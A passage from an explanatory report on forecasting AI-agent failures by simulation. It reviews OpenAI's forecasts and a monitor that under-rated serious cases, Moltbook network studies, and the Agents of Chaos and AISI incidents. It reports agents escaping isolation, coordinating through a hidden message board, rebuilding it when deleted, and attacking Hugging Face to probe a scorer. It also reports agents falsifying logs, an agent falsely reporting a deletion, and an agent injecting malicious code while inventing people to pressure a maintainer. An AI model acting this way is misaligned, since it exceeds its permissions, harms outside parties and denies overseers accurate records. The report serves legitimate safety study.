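The paper reports results that count against the method, including the failed comparison with old rates and a correction that made that comparison less favourable. OpenAI has also published forecasts at release, which outsiders can compare with any rates it publishes later. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives a harassment forecast equivalent to 46.6 per 100,000 replies. The paper's revised forecast was 36.5 and the measured rate was 63.4, so the changes to the simulation made the forecast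 worse in this category.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published the next forecasts and called the method experimental, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with real rates. OpenAI says it will prioritize these comparisons in future. Without this fifth step, readers can't tell whether the forecasts are improving.

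### New and very rare failures

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They say their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran the audit afterwards. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rare failure.

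After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of failure. They conclude that no new kind occurs more than about once in 35,000 replies. A failure at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such kinds, the chance that at least one appeared fewer than ten times would be at most 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit detects every kind with at least ten examples, which the researchers haven't shown.

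The GPT-5.5 card gives a reason for doubt. OpenAI tested whether the model that monitors its coding agents would still recognise a category of cases after that category was removed from its instructions. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at severity level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4 at the time, so they would have missed most of the serious cases.

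OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. On the refund platform, which handles two million runs a day, it would happen about every five days. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and then reweighting the results, as in importance sampling. This can't help if no old conversation could trigger the failure.

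### Replays with several agents

Deployment simulation replaces one reply and then stops. In the refund shop, a replay can show that a new model acting as Intake leaves the condition out of its message, but it can't show whether Payments would check the case before paying.

The shop could replay Payments separately, but the messages in its logs come from the old Intake. If the new Intake phrases approvals differently and Payments misreads them, neither replay will reveal the problem.

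In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But they were forecasting how one model behaves towards people, so later turns may still matter among agents. In the simulated social network, for instance, fraudsters succeeded far more often in long conversations than in short ones.

A fuller replay would restore the whole shop at a point in a real conversation and let every agent continue, with a language model as the customer. This would bring back the faults of simulated customers. The simulated tools would also have to stay consistent with one another. If Payments issues a refund, Policy's next order lookup must show it, or the agents may fail because of a contradiction that the real shop would never produce. The original record becomes less useful as the agents' actions diverge from it. If another company runs Payments,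 the shop may not have that agent's records.

Old logs are least useful when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. For example, if the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been tested by replaying earlier tasks one reply at a time, they would have had no one to contact.

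## What deployed populations of agents have shown

To simulate agents realistically, testers need to know how real agents behave when nobody has written a scenario for them. Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026, provides a large public record of such behaviour. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, but people can read the posts.

### Five samples from one forum

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents publish posts in topical communities, comment on posts or other comments, and vote. They usually run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging accounts and other tools. Once an agent's owner adds Moltbook, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it.

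*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) samples the first 12 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) uses the data available on the morning of 2 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period, 40 days. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest dataset, with published averages that imply a network of about 380 agents.

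| Study | Period | Agents | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 |
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | 17,417 | not given | not given |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | about 121,000 | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Ting and colleagues | not given | about 380 | 3,050 | 5,839 |

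Some of these samples have large gaps. Price and colleagues' sample includes fewer agents than Hou and Ji's, although they went on collecting for six more days. It has four posts from 28 January, while Holtz's has 44. Differences between the studies may therefore come from the collection methods as well as from changes on the forum.

### Participation and short paths

A few agents write most of what appears on Moltbook. Holtz describes this with a power law, in which the probability that an agent has written y posts and comments is proportional to

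y^(−1.70).

Agents with 100 contributions are about a fiftieth as common as agents with ten, since 10^1.70 is about 50. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely active agents are much more common than they would be on a bell curve.

Attention is distributed even less equally than posting. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every agent has the same amount and 1 if one agent has everything. Price and colleagues found a Gini of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Without the 16 most upvoted accounts, the Gini for upvotes is 0.837, which is still very unequal.

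To study contacts, researchers draw a link from each agent to every agent it has replied to. The path length between two agents is the fewest links that connect them, ignoring direction. Holtz found an average path length of 2.91, slightly lower than on Facebook in the early 2010s, though Facebook had far more members. An agent's contacts had also often replied to one another. Networks with short paths and interconnected contacts are called small worlds, and many human networks are of this kind.

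A network can have short paths and heavy-tailed activity without any conversation. Suppose one program posts the same greeting once to each of 5,980 other agents, and nobody answers. Any two agents are then at most two steps apart, and one agent is far more active than the rest. Holtz makes the more general point that heavy tails and small worlds also arise in networks that aren't social. If a forum shows popular posts first, for example, posts that become popular early attract more attention. A simulator with such a feed could produce a heavy tail of upvotes no matter what its agents wrote, so matching that tail would be weak evidence that the agents are realistic.

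### Replies, threads and triples

Reciprocity is a better sign of conversation. It is the share of links that have a link in the opposite direction:

reciprocity = (links with a link back) / (all links)

Holtz found 19.7%, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3%, and Price and colleagues 1.0%. The human figures they cite range from 22% to 70%, but the 22% is for Twitter users who follow each other, and following someone takes less effort than replying.

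Much of the gap between the Moltbook figures could come from what counts as a reply. Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, so an author's answer to a comment under their own post didn't count. Holtz's sample contains about 8,000 replies to comments and about 6,900 pairs of agents that replied to each other, so leaving out those replies could remove most of the pairs. A tester who compares a simulated log with Moltbook has to use the same definition for both, because a difference in definition alone could change the results by a factor of 20.

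Conversations were shallow in every sample in which depth was measured. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. The average depth in Holtz's sample was 1.07, and 93.5% of comments received no reply. In the 40-day sample, 85.6% of threads never went beyond depth 1, and only 0.5% reached depth 3.

Hou and Ji looked at groups of three agents. They compared the real network with rewired versions, in which each agent keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing links but a program shuffles who is connected to whom. For each pattern of links among three agents, they calculated

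z = (real frequency − average rewired frequency) / (standard deviation of rewired frequencies).

Groups of three agents with no links between them were more common than in the rewired networks, and nearly every connected pattern was rarer. In human networks, by contrast, two people with a mutual friend often become friends.

But Hou and Ji also found more clustering than in the rewired networks, meaning that connected triples were more likely to form triangles. The two results are hard to reconcile because, if each agent's number of contacts stays the same, extra triangles leave fewer triples unconnected. They counted the three-agent patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents, which may explain the discrepancy.

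How clustered a network appears also depends on the measure. In Holtz's data, on average 47.0% of the pairs among an agent's contacts were in contact with each other, but only 4.3% of connected triples in the whole network formed triangles. The busiest agents dominate the second figure because they belong to huge numbers of triples and most of their contacts never interact with one another.

Communities are groups of agents with many links inside the group and few to outsiders. Modularity, the usual measure of their strength, is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected if agents chose contacts at random. Modularity was 0.303 in Holtz's sample and 0.352 in Ting and colleagues'. Hou and Ji found stronger and more equally sized communities than in rewired networks, but they didn't compare them with human networks. The number of communities means little by itself. Holtz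 found 14, and Price and colleagues found 56 after choosing a setting that favours smaller groups.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of activity | Heavy tail | Heavy tail |
| Average path length | 2.91 | Slightly longer on Facebook |
| Reciprocity | 1% to 20% | 22% to 70% |
| Depth of conversation | Rarely beyond 1 | Often 10 or more on Reddit once a conversation develops |
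| Authors who comment in their own threads | 8.6% | 30% to 40% on Reddit |
| Contacts of the busiest members | Mostly quiet members | Often other busy members |

The agents therefore resemble people in the overall shape of their network but not in how they converse. This affects which failures a simulation of such a forum should look for, because a false claim on Moltbook would probably spread through many agents reading the same post, and much less often through a long chain of replies. The refund shop's agents have to pass each case along a chain, so Moltbook's statistics would be a poor guide to the shop.

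### Doubts about the Moltbook data

Nobody knows how much of Moltbook comes from autonomous agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw that also implied the site did little or nothing to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. Even a real agent may post something because its owner told it to. Other accounts look like simple scripts. Among the 100 most active agents still present at the end of the 40 days, 26% of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second.

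Copied text is another problem. In Holtz's sample, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates, several of which advertised cryptocurrencies, accounted for 16.1% of all messages. A statistic calculated from all messages may therefore describe a few advertising campaigns better than it describes the typical agent.

The first days were also unusual. Holtz found that 94.6% of posts in that period received a comment, compared with 40.4% over 40 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on one day in early February and fewer than 10,000 a day about a week later. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped before the last two days of the study. A simulator tuned to Holtz's data would have been out of date by mid-February.

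Moltbook's software limits what researchers can collect. Price and colleagues could get only 100 comments per post, and Zerhoudi and colleagues obtained only some of the deeper replies, so the threads in their data may look shallower than they were. These limits can't fully explain the shallow threads, because Holtz could collect up to 1,000 comments per post, including replies, and still found them.

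The most important doubt is that the agents' behaviour may reflect Moltbook's instructions to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to these instructions from archived copies. Strict limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in their checklist. After Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. The lack of votes, with 97.3% of comments receiving none, may therefore be due more to the checklist than to the agents themselves.

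This makes simulation somewhat easier, because a tester can copy the checklist. It also means that one file on one server can change the behaviour of every agent that follows it, and a shared cause like this makes failures occur together.

Ting and colleagues argue that comparing agents with people isn't very useful because the two have different motivations. That is a fair objection if the question is how social the agents are. But a tester needs to compare real agents with simulated ones, and none of the five studies measures a simulated forum the way it measures a real one.

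### Agents with real tools

Moltbook's public records show what agents wrote but not what they did to files or e-mail accounts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues could observe both in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents with e-mail, a chat server, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

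In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the e-mail containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it suggested resetting the whole account, and the researcher agreed. Ash then erased the e-mail set-up on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox. The next day Ash wrote about the episode on Moltbook at its owner's request, which illustrates how hard it is to tell from a post alone whether the agent or a person initiated it.

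Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an e-mail, but supplied it when asked for the full e-mail. In a test of endless loops, two agents that had to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour. The researchers designed this test after an earlier exchange alarmed an agent's owner, who shut the agent down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages in that earlier exchange, so it was not a loop.

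The study describes eleven cases, but Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to estimate failure rates. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. The cases are best used as a list of details that a simulation would need. To reproduce Ash's mistake, for example, the simulation must keep two copies of the mailbox, so that erasing one leaves the other. A language model that imitates the e-mail program might confirm the deletion without modeling the second copy, and the failure would then be missing from the log.

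People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless their owners told them to. A simulation that gives every agent a turn every few minutes could therefore exaggerate how much agents do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Five months later, other agents took far more initiative in the attack on Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

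The supposedly isolated agents ran on several models, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used, and one agent turned that system into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

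The agents divided the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments and others passing on parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked. They believed it would check whether they had solved their tasks as intended, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check.

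The agents joined because others had already joined, so this was one event with many participants. Neither 1,200 nor 700 can therefore be used to calculate a failure rate.

The evidence also has gaps. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Some communication was missing from the data. Agents had also falsified parts of the record, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Anyone searching logs for failures has to consider that the agents may be able to alter them.

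### Ten of 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted a computer-security challenge across 122 runs. In ten runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

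Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5% to 14.4%. This average hides large differences between the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | below about 7% |

The overall rate would probably have been higher with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, even if no model had behaved differently.

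All these intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent, but AISI's were not. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show.

The rate also applies only to AISI's conditions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some faulty instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Changing any of these conditions could change the rate, so a company can't forecast incidents by multiplying its own number of runs by 8.2%. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

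Outside experts disagreed about what the incidents had in common. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses that people had asked the systems to hack and given them the means. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the agents reached the outside world in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their isolation, whereas AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

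Martin's distinction matters most for simulation. A tester could reproduce AISI's open connection by including one, but reproducing OpenAI's case requires an isolation system with a flaw the tester doesn't know about.

### Would a simulation have produced these incidents?

An incident can serve as a test of earlier simulators, because a simulator that lacks something the incident required cannot produce it. The table lists four features and whether the simulated worlds of language-model agents had them.

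| Feature | Hugging Face | AISI | Earlier simulated worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A channel between agents that were supposed to work alone | Yes | Yes, through public messages | Not by design; the fraud benchmark had a private channel, but its designers provided it |
| Many copies of one model | Yes, on a very large scale | Yes, in repeated runs | Yes, from towns of ten agents to a network of 1,100 |
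| Access to real outside systems | Yes, against OpenAI's intention | Yes, on purpose | Limited internet access in the simulated towns |
| Tasks with no permitted solution | Yes, by mistake | Some agents believed so | None reported |

No simulated world combined all four features, though each except impossible tasks had appeared at least partially somewhere. The simulated towns came closest to an unplanned channel, since some of their agents tried to contact other towns. But each town had only ten agents, far too few to show hundreds of agents organising themselves.

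A simulation that followed OpenAI's plan would have left out the message board. A tester can avoid this by treating isolation as an assumption that may fail. For the refund shop, the tester would list every system where one agent can leave something for another to find, such as the order database or case notes, and then run many agents with access to all of them. Closing one channel may not be enough. According to Scientific American, after OpenAI deleted its agents' message board, the agents rebuilt it by another method.

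I chose the four features after reading what had happened, which makes them look more obvious than they were. Beforehand, they would have been among many features that might matter, along with the length of the run, the wording of the instructions and the way the test is scored. Twenty such features give 1,140 possible combinations of three. To show with 95% confidence that each combination leads to an incident in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester would need about 341,000 runs without an incident, and each run may involve thousands of agents.

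The attack also surprised experts, including one of the outside investigators, who wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence. A fairer test of foresight would be for developers to publish, before a system is released, a list of the features they intend to simulate, so that others can check it against the next incident.
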